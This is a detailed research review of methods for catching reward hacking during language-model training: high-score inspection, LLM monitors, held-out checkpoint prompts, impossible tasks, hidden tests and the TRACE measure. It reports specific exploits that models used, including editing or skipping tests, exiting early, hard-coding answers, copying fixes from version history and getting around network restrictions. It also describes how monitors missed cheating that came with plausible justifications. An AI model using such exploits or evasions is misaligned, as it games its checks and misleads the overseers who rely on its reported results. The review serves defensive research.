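| LLM monitor | A small computing bill, then expert time for the flagged outputs | Successful and failed attempts that are visible in the output | Many hacks in long tasks with tools |
| Comparison with a physical limit | Calculating a limit for every task | Impossible results | Exploits that stay within the limit |
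| Reading every run of a task | Far more expert time | Failed attempts as well as successful ones | Exploits that the reader doesn't recognise |

Reviewers also can't use high scores to choose which outputs to inspect when many outputs share the maximum, as METR found with the capped scores on HCAST, another of its task sets. A monitor still works in that case, and OpenAI has used one on a model in training.

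No larger comparison of high-score inspection with an LLM monitor seems to have been published, though one would not need to be enormous. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of exploits, the high-score rule catches 60%, and their misses are independent. A study would then need about 85 confirmed exploits to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one output in 200 is an exploit, the study would have to check about 17,000 outputs, far fewer than a single training run produces.

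The difficult part of comparing two methods is confirming the exploits. If researchers count only the exploits that at least one method found, they can't tell how many both missed. They would also have to read a large random sample of outputs, or plant known exploits among outputs that have none. Planting exploits takes less work, but the researchers would be choosing how highly the exploits score, and the high-score rule's performance depends on those scores.

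<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: the researcher asked you to confirm that the copy of METR's June 2025 report (S7) may be used, because the fetch tool had marked the original "not to be used". I found no answer, so I did not draw on that copy. What the section says about the report comes from your brief and the other pages, and its mentions carry no S7 marker. For the same reason it describes one RE-Bench exploit instead of two. If you confirm the copy, the second exploit and METR's own rates can be added. -->

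## Observations of top-scored outputs over a training run

METR compared its two methods on finished models. During training, reviewers can also compare a model's latest outputs with its earlier ones. This can expose exploits such as the goodbyes and the apologies, which look normal in a single reply and become suspicious only as they appear in more replies.

### Following the top responses across checkpoints

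Each training batch contains different prompts, so new wording in the outputs at step 100 may reflect the new prompts. Reviewers can rule this out by using the same prompts for each review.

1. Before training, they set aside a fixed set of prompts, say 50, and keep them out of the training data.
2. At every checkpoint, and once before training begins, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt under the same settings.
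3. The scorer used in training ranks the responses, and the reviewers keep the top two for each prompt.
4. A program compares these 100 responses with those from earlier checkpoints. It counts words, phrases and openings, measures length, and checks whether responses to unrelated prompts are becoming more alike.
5. The reviewers grade the responses by a measure of quality that plays no part in training.
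6. They read examples of whatever has changed.

A 200-step run with a checkpoint every 20 steps yields 1,100 top responses. If an expert has time to read only 100, it makes sense to let the program find the changes and to read mainly around those.

Wang and colleagues recommend a similar search after watching AI agents look for exploits in the logs of their rubric-scored runs. The successful agents sampled outputs from the whole run, formed a guess about the exploit, counted how often it appeared at several checkpoints, and then looked more closely at the steps where it became common. One agent compared only the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the exploit but dated its start to step 631, the end of the run, when it had actually taken hold around step 116. Wang and colleagues therefore advise human auditors not to read only the latest high-scoring outputs. In their view, a convincing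 report shows that the exploit was rare at first, identifies when it became more common, and shows that training kept rewarding it.

An outside measure of quality can share the scorer's weaknesses. In one run, the judge gave extra points for self-praise. The model trained with this bias scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, while a model trained without it scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. A reviewer who relied on Arena-Hard would have concluded that training was going well. Bai and colleagues' held-out preference model could also share the scorer's weaknesses.

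### Why a rare exploit can appear early among the top responses

An exploit usually spreads because responses that use it score above the average for their prompt. If they score far above it, they will often be the highest-scoring responses to their prompts while the exploit is still rare overall. Suppose a share $p$ of all responses contain the exploit, and these always outscore responses without it. With 16 responses per prompt, the share of top responses that contain the exploit is $1-(1-p)^{16}$.

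| Share of all responses | Share of top responses |
|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 97% |

Half of the top responses contain the exploit when only 4.2% of all responses do. On a chart, the exploit rate among top responses would therefore rise steeply well before the rate among all responses.

In practice the lead may be shorter, since a positive advantage means only that a response beat its group's average. An exploit that lifts weak responses to fifth place out of 16 can still spread, and a reviewer who reads only the top two would miss it at first. Reading a sample of all the above-average responses would catch it, but exploits that rank first would then make up a smaller share of what the reviewer reads.

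Wang and colleagues planted exploits in their judge, which added 0.5 to the score of any response with a chosen feature. They then measured how many outputs scoring at least 0.99 had that feature. A response with the feature needed only 0.49 from the unbiased judge to enter this group, while other responses needed a nearly perfect score.

They date the start of hacking to the step at which the feature is common among the high-scoring outputs (15% to 30%, depending on the threshold) and the average bonus over all outputs reaches 0.08 to 0.12. Each bonus is 0.5, so 16% to 24% of all outputs already have the feature by then. The exploit is established by that step, so the dates can't show how much earlier it spread among the top outputs than among the rest.

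Hacking began at step 68 when the judge favoured a reassuring tone in health answers, but only at step 478 when it favoured self-praise in an instruction-following task. Two of the eight planted biases never led to hacking. Features that already tended to accompany good answers spread sooner. They are harder for a reviewer to flag as hacks, because the first top-scored responses with such a feature will often be good. Once hacking had begun, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. Checkpoints 100 steps apart would be too sparse to catch the rise.

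### Planted words in a small model

A cheaper experiment gives a closer view of the earliest stage. For Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company trained Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, with a reward made of two parts:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{visible}} + w\,r_{\text{hidden}}$$

The visible part of the reward scores the task in the prompt. The hidden part is 1 if the response contains a secret word and 0 otherwise, and $w$ sets its weight. The prompt never mentions the word, so the model can find it only by chance. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

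| Secret word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rarity only delays it. Above a starting share of about 1%, each doubling of that share shortened the delay by three to five training steps.

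The figures for the rarest words are less precise than they look. All six starting shares correspond to whole numbers out of 640 (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535), so they probably come from samples of 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in a single story, and its true starting share could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The run still shows that a word this uncommon can reach almost half of all stories, but not how rarity below 1% affects the speed of spread, or that every rare exploit will spread. The learning rate was also 100 times that of the counselling run, so the number of steps may not apply to larger models.

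If 0.16% of stories contain "Tuesday", the word would appear in about one in five batches of 128 stories. The bonus would tend to lift that story towards the top of its batch, but a reviewer would see only a forest story set on a Tuesday. The word becomes suspicious when it appears in the top stories of several later batches.

In a related experiment, Prime Intellect gave a hidden reward for the word "silver" in short texts that also had to satisfy rules about length and wording. The word's frequency stayed near zero, then climbed to about half of all responses over roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of take-off, which the company defines as the word's frequency crossing 50% and staying above it. This timing is nearly guaranteed, because a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at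 $p=0.5$. The peak explains why the word spreads fastest around that point, but it comes too late for an early warning. In a real run, nobody would know the hidden reward, so they couldn't measure its variance.

Changes in how often the model uses unrewarded words may be a more practical clue. When the run rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories with "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Prime Intellect thinks the model moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories, where a named weekday fits better. A reviewer who compared vocabulary between checkpoints might notice the new style first and then look for its cause. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such side effects, because the word already suits a forest story.

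The experiments also suggest that the fixed set should include prompts that the model nearly always passes and prompts that it nearly always fails. The secret word, "silver", appeared in half of responses after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, and after 47 when the model already passed its only check every time. With seven moderately difficult checks, it took 77 steps. When a model can't gain more from the task itself, using the secret word is the main way to raise its reward.

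### The spread of "Okay" and "galactic"

Baldo and colleagues drew similar curves for patterns that nobody had planted. They gave successive checkpoints of the counselling model the same 1,000 held-out conversations. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. They did the same with a model trained to write short stories, using 971 held-out prompts. By the end of training, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

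As with the apologies, someone reading the top-scored response to each prompt would easily have noticed the repetition by then. But the curves cover all responses, so they don't show whether the repeated words dominated the top-scored ones earlier.

Scores on the outside benchmarks fell in both runs. The story model peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. In the counselling run, the largest decline was in the part of the benchmark that measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases. That score fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 late in the run, while the overall score fell by only 0.30, so the separate parts of a quality score can show a problem more clearly than the total. The overall score still declined, from 3.85 to 3.54, when Baldo and colleagues had a different language model grade the conversations.

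The patterns also appeared in text that the reward model didn't score. The story model reasons before it writes, and the share of its reasoning that included the name of the Reddit forum where the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. The same comparisons are worth running on the reasoning as well as the responses.

In a parallel run, where penalties held such patterns down, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 rollouts every five steps. They told it which rollouts had a positive advantage and asked it to focus on those. Over 200 steps, it read about 1,280 rollouts, or 1.25% of the run, and in counselling it identified 20 patterns. The 32 rollouts were picked at random, two from each of 16 prompts, so patterns that are already fairly common can be found without reading the highest-scoring outputs.

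### How many clean readings rule out an exploit

Suppose a reviewer reads $n$ randomly chosen outputs and finds no exploit. If the exploit occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

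If a reviewer reads 100 outputs and finds no exploit, that rules out only rates above about 3%. To rule out a rate of 0.16%, the starting rate of "Tuesday", the reviewer would have to read nearly 1,900 outputs without finding one. At five minutes each, that would take about 156 hours, and the result would hold for only one checkpoint, because the exploit might be common a few dozen steps later.

Reading top responses can reduce the work, but only if the exploit ranks first often enough. If it always ranks first among 16 responses to the same prompt, one clean top response means the other 15 are clean too. About 117 top responses then rule out the same 0.16% rate, and reading them takes less than ten hours. If the exploit ranks first only half the time when it occurs, the reviewer needs about 235. If it never ranks first, reading top responses cannot rule it out.

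Both calculations also assume that the reader recognises the exploit and that it is equally likely on every prompt. An exploit that depends on one faulty test may be common on a single prompt and absent from the rest. In that case the number of prompts matters more than the number of readings.

The same arithmetic probably explains some failures of automatic monitors. Wang and colleagues tried one that read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and it raised no alarm in three of their six hacked runs. If an exploit occurs in 30% of outputs, a random sample of three will contain no example of it about a third of the time. Showing the monitor the scores did not help, but it still read the same number of outputs and could not choose which ones.

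### Attempts to predict when an exploit will spread

Reading the top-scored outputs reveals an exploit only after the model has produced it. Three groups have tried to forecast how an exploit would spread, each using exploits they already knew about.

*SimHack* predicts the step at which half of all rollouts are hacks, before the run in question begins. It draws on 325 training runs in which small Qwen3 models wrote programs for a grader with a known loophole. One loophole let a model supply its own tests, and the other let it hard-code the answers to visible examples. The simulator gives every prompt a probability for each of three behaviours: a correct solution, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes $B_t$ and updates the probabilities $S_t$:

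$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one prompt can make hacks on other prompts more likely.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then applied it to eight unseen training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. For each set-up, they compared the median predicted step with the median real one. The two differed by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual orders of the set-ups had a correlation of 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because repeated runs differ so much.

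*SimHack* also qualifies Prime Intellect's finding about starting rates, because models that hacked more before training sometimes took longer to reach the halfway mark than models that hacked less. The results are compatible, since Prime Intellect changed only the secret word, while *SimHack* compared different models and training set-ups. A low starting rate is still poor reassurance about a new run. More rollouts per prompt could make the hacks appear earlier, perhaps because the model has more chances to find the exploit. If 0.1% of rollouts contain the exploit, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 6% chance.

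The simulator can also identify the prompts whose hacks are most likely to spread to others. With the visible-examples loophole, blatant hard-coding eventually took over, although ordinary wrong programs that passed the examples were fairly common and hard-coding had been much rarer. One program from the highest-ranked prompt returned a memorised number for a five-by-five grid and zero for most other inputs. Highly ranked prompts would be good candidates for the fixed set, but a team would need data from earlier runs in the same environment to identify them.

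Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs of reward hacking in what the model knows about its grader. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems with three known loopholes in the tests. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how. Their score is the share of solutions for which two other language models judged that the model understood all three points.

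The score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before the share of outputs that were hacks settled above 25%. Where the score was high but fewer than 5% of outputs were hacks, the share rose to 37% 20 steps later. Where the score was low but 15% to 30% of outputs were already hacks, it reached only 25%. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the data, so the 40-step lead may not hold elsewhere.

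Tracking the model's success on a complete set of tests would also have given a warning in this run. Its success rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its training reward continued to rise. Before outright hacks became common, the model went through a stage of writing solutions that passed the training tests but only part of the full set.

When the researchers switched to the complete tests partway through training, hacks fell from 40% of outputs to 3%, but the score hardly changed. After they restored the flawed tests, hacks returned to 25% of outputs in 22 steps, a level that had taken 164 steps to reach the first time. Clean top outputs after a repair may mean only that the exploit no longer increases the reward, so reviewers need to check them again whenever the scorer changes.

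EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate exploit rates too low to measure directly. It started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, recorded how often the exploit followed, and weighted each exploit by how likely the model was to write that opening on its own. The method could be badly wrong early in training. At the first checkpoint, its estimate was about 100,000 times lower than the true rate of 0.03%.

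The trend in the estimates was more useful. Over the first three checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% of outputs from ten in which it did not. With only the first two checkpoints, the AUROC was 0.90. EleutherAI considers this test too easy, because it mostly distinguished a model trained on examples of exploits from models that were not. The test also used ordinary fine-tuning on those examples instead of reinforcement learning.

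At an early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in 35 of 56 successful exploits. Later, only about one in six lacked such words. The first exploits looked accidental, so a reviewer who searches the reasoning for signs of intent will probably find the exploits late.

### What developers report about their own runs

Some developers now examine more training transcripts than any group of experts could read. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a review of several hundred thousand transcripts. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic used software that summarises transcripts and then summarises the summaries.

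The review found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A random sample of 100 episodes would miss all attempts 95% of the time, and a reviewer would have to read about 6,000 episodes without finding an attempt to rule out such a rate. About four in five attempts failed, so a review of the highest-scored outputs would probably have missed most of them. It might have found the successful ones if they earned high rewards, but the summary doesn't include their scores.

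The practice dates to at least 2025, when Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had a section called "Reinforcement learning behavior review". Dealing with problems may now be harder than finding them. *SimHack* cites an August 2026 post by Anthropic as reporting that loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes regular audits of training transcripts and an AI grader that checks groups of responses. The grader sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, and their share stayed below 2% throughout the run. That figure counts only the hacks the grader recognised. Since confirmed hacks drop down the ranking, the outputs that still score highest are a good place to look for hacks the grader missed.

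*Avalon-M1* (2026) explains why inspecting environments (the tasks, tools and tests that a model trains with) before training isn't enough. The developers had inspected theirs, but still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public environment's feedback revealed the names of hidden tests. Another left the correct solution in the project's version history, where the model could look it up.

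A fixed set of held-out prompts could easily miss such leaks, because the leaks exist only in particular environments. The final program may also be flawless, since the model copied it from a correct source. Reviewers therefore have to read every action in rollouts from the training run to find these exploits.

### False alarms from a model that is improving

Training is supposed to change the top responses. A model that learns to check its arithmetic will write longer answers, and one that learns a good method will use it repeatedly. Responses can therefore become longer, more repetitive and less varied while the model is making real progress.

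Changes in length and formatting misled some of the AI agents in Wang and colleagues' tests. One agent reported hacking at step 158, citing growing length, in a run where the planted self-praise took hold only at step 460. Another raised the alarm at step 121 instead of step 301 because of extra formatting. But an early alarm isn't always false. One fixed monitor flagged signs of self-praise 188 steps before the official start, which by definition comes only after the feature is common. It may have detected the first real cases, although the step it flagged varied so widely between repeated trials that luck is just as plausible.

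A program that compares many words will also flag some by chance. If it tests 5,000 words between two checkpoints, with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will flag about 50 even if nothing has changed. Reviewers can ignore words that don't persist at the next checkpoint or that occur under only one prompt. Baldo and colleagues used a similar filter, keeping a suspected pattern only if it appeared in responses to at least two prompts.

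Reviewers can test the reward model directly for a simple pattern. For example, they could remove "Okay" from the start of 50 replies and score both versions. If the scores fall although the advice is the same, the reward model overrates the opening. A galactic setting is harder to remove from a story, so experts would have to compare top stories from early and late checkpoints, without knowing which were which, and judge whether the later ones are better or merely more alike.

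## Evidence on pass-or-fail rewards in code and mathematics

A pass-or-fail verifier gives every passing output the same reward, so reviewers can't use it to rank those outputs and track the top ones through a training run. They can still read the outputs that passed, but they need another way to decide which to read first.

### Too many outputs at the top

In a batch of 512 rollouts with a 60% pass rate, 307 rollouts pass and all score 1. If 2% of these are false passes, the batch contains about six. A reviewer who reads ten passes at random has an 18% chance of finding at least one false pass, and would have to read about 120 to raise that chance to 95%.

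Using the score to exclude failures still helps a little, raising the share of false passes in what the reviewer reads from 1.2% to 2%. It helps far more when passes are rare. With a 5% pass rate, only 26 outputs pass, and a reviewer spending five minutes on each could read them all in just over two hours.

Passing responses all get the same reward, but sorting them by advantage partly ranks them. If a share $p$ of the responses to a prompt pass, each pass has an advantage of $1-p$. With 16 responses, a single pass has an advantage of 0.94, while each of 15 passes has 0.06. The sort therefore puts rare successes on hard prompts first, and training reinforces these most. It can't rank passes on the same prompt against each other, and it puts passes last if every response to their prompt passes, even if they all use the same exploit.

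METR could not pick out reward hacking on HCAST by score, because many HCAST tasks return only 0 or 1 and none returns more than 1. A successful exploit therefore gets the same score as a legitimate success. METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the runs of OpenAI's o3, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs, but warned that it may have missed some.

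Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where METR could look for anomalous scores. Better detection may explain part of the gap, but RE-Bench also let o3 see the entire scoring function. METR thinks this may have made cheating easier and prompted the model to consider it.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Reviewers don't need to rank outputs on tasks where every pass is false. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). They used a language model to change the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In one version, a single test requires a wrong result. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. The researchers told the agents to prioritize the written task over the tests,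 so an agent that passes has almost certainly disobeyed that instruction.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, it passed only three of the 103 tasks with one wrong test (2.9%).

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On similar SWE-bench tasks, its rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could report a faulty task and stop. Reviewers who use impossible tasks to compare checkpoints therefore have to keep the prompt and tools the same.

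Impossible tasks also have to stay out of training. Every honest attempt at one scores 0 and only a cheat scores 1, so training on them would reinforce only cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* lists a related idea that the group wants to test, which is to include "canaries" in an evaluation set. These are easily hackable problems that could show when a model begins to exploit its verifier.

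Impossible tasks can show that a model cheats, but not which of its passes on ordinary tasks are false. They may also miss some kinds of cheating, because cheating varies with task difficulty. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks, perhaps because an agent has to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it. But *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which studied tasks that have honest solutions, found that models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants. Difficulty can make honest work less likely to succeed and also make some exploits harder to carry out, so test tasks should include both easy and hard ones.

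### Passes on problems the model could not solve before

An impossible task is the extreme case of a hard one. Suppose every attempt at any problem has a 0.5% chance of passing by using an exploit. The share of passes that are false then depends on how often the model can solve the problem without one.

| Chance of an honest pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
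| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 0 | 100% |

A reviewer who reads ten passes on problems in the first row has an 8% chance of seeing an exploit, compared with 98% for problems with a 1% chance of an honest pass. Sorting problems by the model's past pass rate requires no new measurements, since the run has already recorded the results.

The calculation assumes that the exploit works equally well on every problem. If only one easy problem has a faulty test, this order would put that problem near the end of the list.

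A sudden rise in a problem's pass rate is also worth checking. If the model has solved a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance of three or more passes in 16 new attempts is about four in 1,000. A run with thousands of such problems will produce a few of these by chance. Eight passes out of 16 would almost never happen by chance, so the model has probably either learned to solve the problem or found an exploit.

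The rise in reward isn't always sudden. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained a model on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. When the prompt stated the answer directly, the reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. When the model first had to calculate the answer from a short expression, the reward rose more slowly with each extra step of calculation, but all the runs ended near the maximum. An exploit that takes some skill can therefore produce a reward curve that looks like ordinary learning.

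Ordinary learning can also look like an exploit. A model that learns the answer format a strict checker expects will suddenly pass problems it could already solve. No published study seems to have measured how many false passes reviewers find by sorting on past pass rates, so the case for sorting this way rests mainly on the arithmetic.

### Hidden and stronger tests

Developers can also run the accepted programs on a second set of tests that the model never sees and that don't affect the reward. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this to help label 173,561 attempts at programming problems by a small Qwen model. Each problem had 12 hidden test cases. They counted an attempt as a successful exploit if it contained a shortcut, passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

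In the part of the data where the model could not edit the tests, 150 attempts used shortcuts that also passed the hidden tests. Honest attempts can also fail hidden tests. EleutherAI created roughly 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and compared the rewards from deliberately flawed verifiers with those from a secure one. Many of the differences came from honest but buggy programs that the flawed verifiers didn't test thoroughly enough.

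The stronger tests may themselves be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an experiment with MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, but inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong. In the same study, training on weak tests made the scores unreliable without making the model worse. It raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed the results on held-out problems.

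A model that searches for gaps in the tests can find more to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker got a known-incorrect patch (a proposed code change) past the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of SWE-bench. With only one try, it succeeded on 18.4%.

A reviewer could start with programs that pass every visible test but fail nearly all the hidden ones. A program that has memorised the visible answers should fail on almost any other input, while an ordinary bug often affects only unusual inputs.

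### Changes to the test files

In Jiang and colleagues' study, when the model could edit the tests, it did so in 98.2% of the attempts that used shortcuts. A reviewer could have found nearly all of these attempts by checking which files had changed. In ordinary software work, though, programmers often have good reason to update tests, so an edit alone doesn't prove cheating.

OpenAI researchers used a stricter check for one experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed all the tests as the agent had left them, but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes. This check ignores harmless edits and needs only one more run of the tests.

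The check for edited tests misses other exploits, and how much this matters depends on the model. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did over 79% of their cheating by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 also changed how values compare with each other, returned different results when the tests repeated a call, and wrote special cases for the tests. Each of these three methods accounted for more than 14% of their cheating, so the check would have missed at least two fifths of it.

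Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but didn't prevent other methods of cheating. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from solutions that allowed for unexpected tests, so even on an impossible task, a pass isn't quite proof of cheating.

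### Correct solutions copied from a project's history

Hidden tests and restored test files do not reveal whether an agent has copied the correct solution. SWE-bench uses bugs that programmers have already fixed, and some copies of the projects still contained the fix in their version history, the record of changes to the code. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, noted that users of SWE-bench Verified had found agents searching this history for information about later changes to the code.

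The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the same behaviour in training. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, agents found many new ways to do this, including reconnecting their local copy of a project to its public source. The developers could not turn off the network, because agents need it to install software and look up documentation. They improved the software that blocks such attempts, then read trajectories by hand and concluded that the behaviour had effectively stopped.

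Removing the later history isn't enough if the solution is also stored elsewhere. Agents described in *Maco-RL* (2026) recovered missing code from leftover build files and from parallel copies of the project. *MiMo-V2.6* notes that developers may leave traces of the reference solution behind if they build the project with that solution applied while preparing a task.

*One to More, More to One* (2026) calls this solution leakage and distinguishes it from exploits that earn a reward for an incorrect solution. Reviewers have to read the agent's actions to find solution leakage, as with the leaks in *Avalon-M1*.

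Copying can be very common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in June 2026, Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used a language model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. At that rate, ten successful attempts chosen at random would almost certainly include several copied solutions.

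*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that a simple filter for suspicious commands in the logs would also flag honest agents, because the commands that reveal later changes are common in ordinary work.

Thaman reports correctness and exploitation separately. In one run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log. It found a file the task didn't mention, which contained precomputed answers, and copied them in two steps. An honest solution would take about eight. The grader marked the output correct, but a separate rule flagged the run because o3 had read that file.

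Thaman then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. This is encouraging, but a sample this small is still compatible with exploits in up to 6% of unflagged runs, which is a loose limit given that the models' measured exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

### Success with too little reasoning

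o3's two-step solution illustrates another way to rank passes, since exploits often take less work than the task. The length of the written reasoning is a poor measure of that work, because a model can write a long justification for an answer it already has. Wang, Joshi and colleagues instead measure how early in its reasoning the model could have earned the reward. They cut the reasoning off at several points, force the model to answer immediately, and record the average reward. Their measure, TRACE, is the area under the resulting curve:

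$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 R(t)\,dt$$

Here $R(t)$ is the average proxy reward when the model answers after a fraction $t$ of its reasoning. The score is about 0.1 if the model can give the rewarded answer only after 90% of its reasoning, and about 0.9 if it can do so after 10%.

The researchers trained models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics set-up, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. To identify hacks, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong answer or removed the loophole from the verifier, then checked whether the model still succeeded.

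In their first test, they compared only responses with a reward of 1, the situation a reviewer faces when scores are tied. They flagged a response if its TRACE score was above the model's average before training. In both mathematics and code, TRACE outperformed language models that read the reasoning.

In another test, a small Qwen model answered mathematics problems with and without the disguised answer in the prompt. TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0, while a much larger monitor levelled off near 0.7. F1 combines the share of hacks a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. In code, TRACE reached about 0.6, and the monitor stayed below 0.1. The monitor did badly because the models wrote plausible reasoning to justify answers they had taken from the prompt.

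TRACE also helped identify a loophole that was present in only about a quarter of the training problems. The researchers divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them. It correctly concluded that the ID numbers revealed the answers. When they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find the loophole. A reviewer could also compare the groups by reading a few responses from each.

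The measure has several weak points. Easy problems also need little reasoning, so a high score is most suspicious on a problem the model used to find hard. A model that keeps reasoning after finding the answer will get a high score without cheating. If the model already uses exploits before training, the threshold will be too high. The method also can't assess a response without reasoning, and one small coding model learned to skip its reasoning entirely.

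TRACE is probably better suited to short answers than to long tasks with tools. The planted loopholes took almost no effort to use, whereas an agent may work hard to get around its tests. TRACE also requires many extra answers. Checking 307 passes, with five answers at each of ten cut-off points, would take about 15,000 short generations.

### A monitor during OpenAI's training run

An LLM monitor can also rank passing outputs by how suspicious they look. Baker and colleagues tested such a monitor while OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time. That model had to add features to software projects so that all the tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker model, checked its work for attempts to get around the tests.

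The model discovered two exploits that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Both spread quickly. The team then fixed the bugs that allowed them, and their use fell sharply.

Both exploits left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could later find them with a simple search and measure how many the monitor had caught. They compared a monitor that saw the model's reasoning and actions with one that saw only the actions and final output.

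| Exploit | Caught with reasoning | Caught from actions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 93% | 40% |
| Skipping tests | 97% | 80% |
| Both together | 95% | 60% |

The monitor wasn't essential for finding either exploit. Researchers noticed the first at the same time as the monitor detected it. The monitor detected the second before they did, but they think they would have found it soon after, because an exploit this common appears even in a small random sample.

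The monitor was more useful for exploits that worked only on particular problems. It flagged programs that used placeholders instead of real solutions on problems with weak tests, and others that read the expected results from the test files. Some agents found the reference solution in compiled files that developers had failed to remove. Others changed software that the tests depended on, which got around a rule against editing the tests. Small spikes in the number of flags often came from such problems. Reviewers could therefore look for problems with an unusual number of flags and read several passing solutions to each.

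Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of the 301 honest passes in the earlier batch. If it also catches 95% of the six false passes, the reviewer has about 21 outputs to read, five or six of them false. If it catches 60%, the reviewer has about 19 to read, three or four of them false. In both cases, ten outputs chosen from those flagged are far more likely to include an exploit than ten chosen from all the passes.

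The 95% figure applies only to two simple exploits the researchers already knew about. They say they rarely found hacks the monitor had missed, but they call this anecdotal and want to study it more systematically.

ImpossibleBench is a more demanding test because almost every pass on its tasks comes from cheating. Claude monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. In one case that a monitor missed, the task was to make a program use new setting names instead of outdated ones, but the altered test required it to prefer the outdated name. The agent wrote code that passed the altered test and justified it as backward compatibility, which the monitor accepted.

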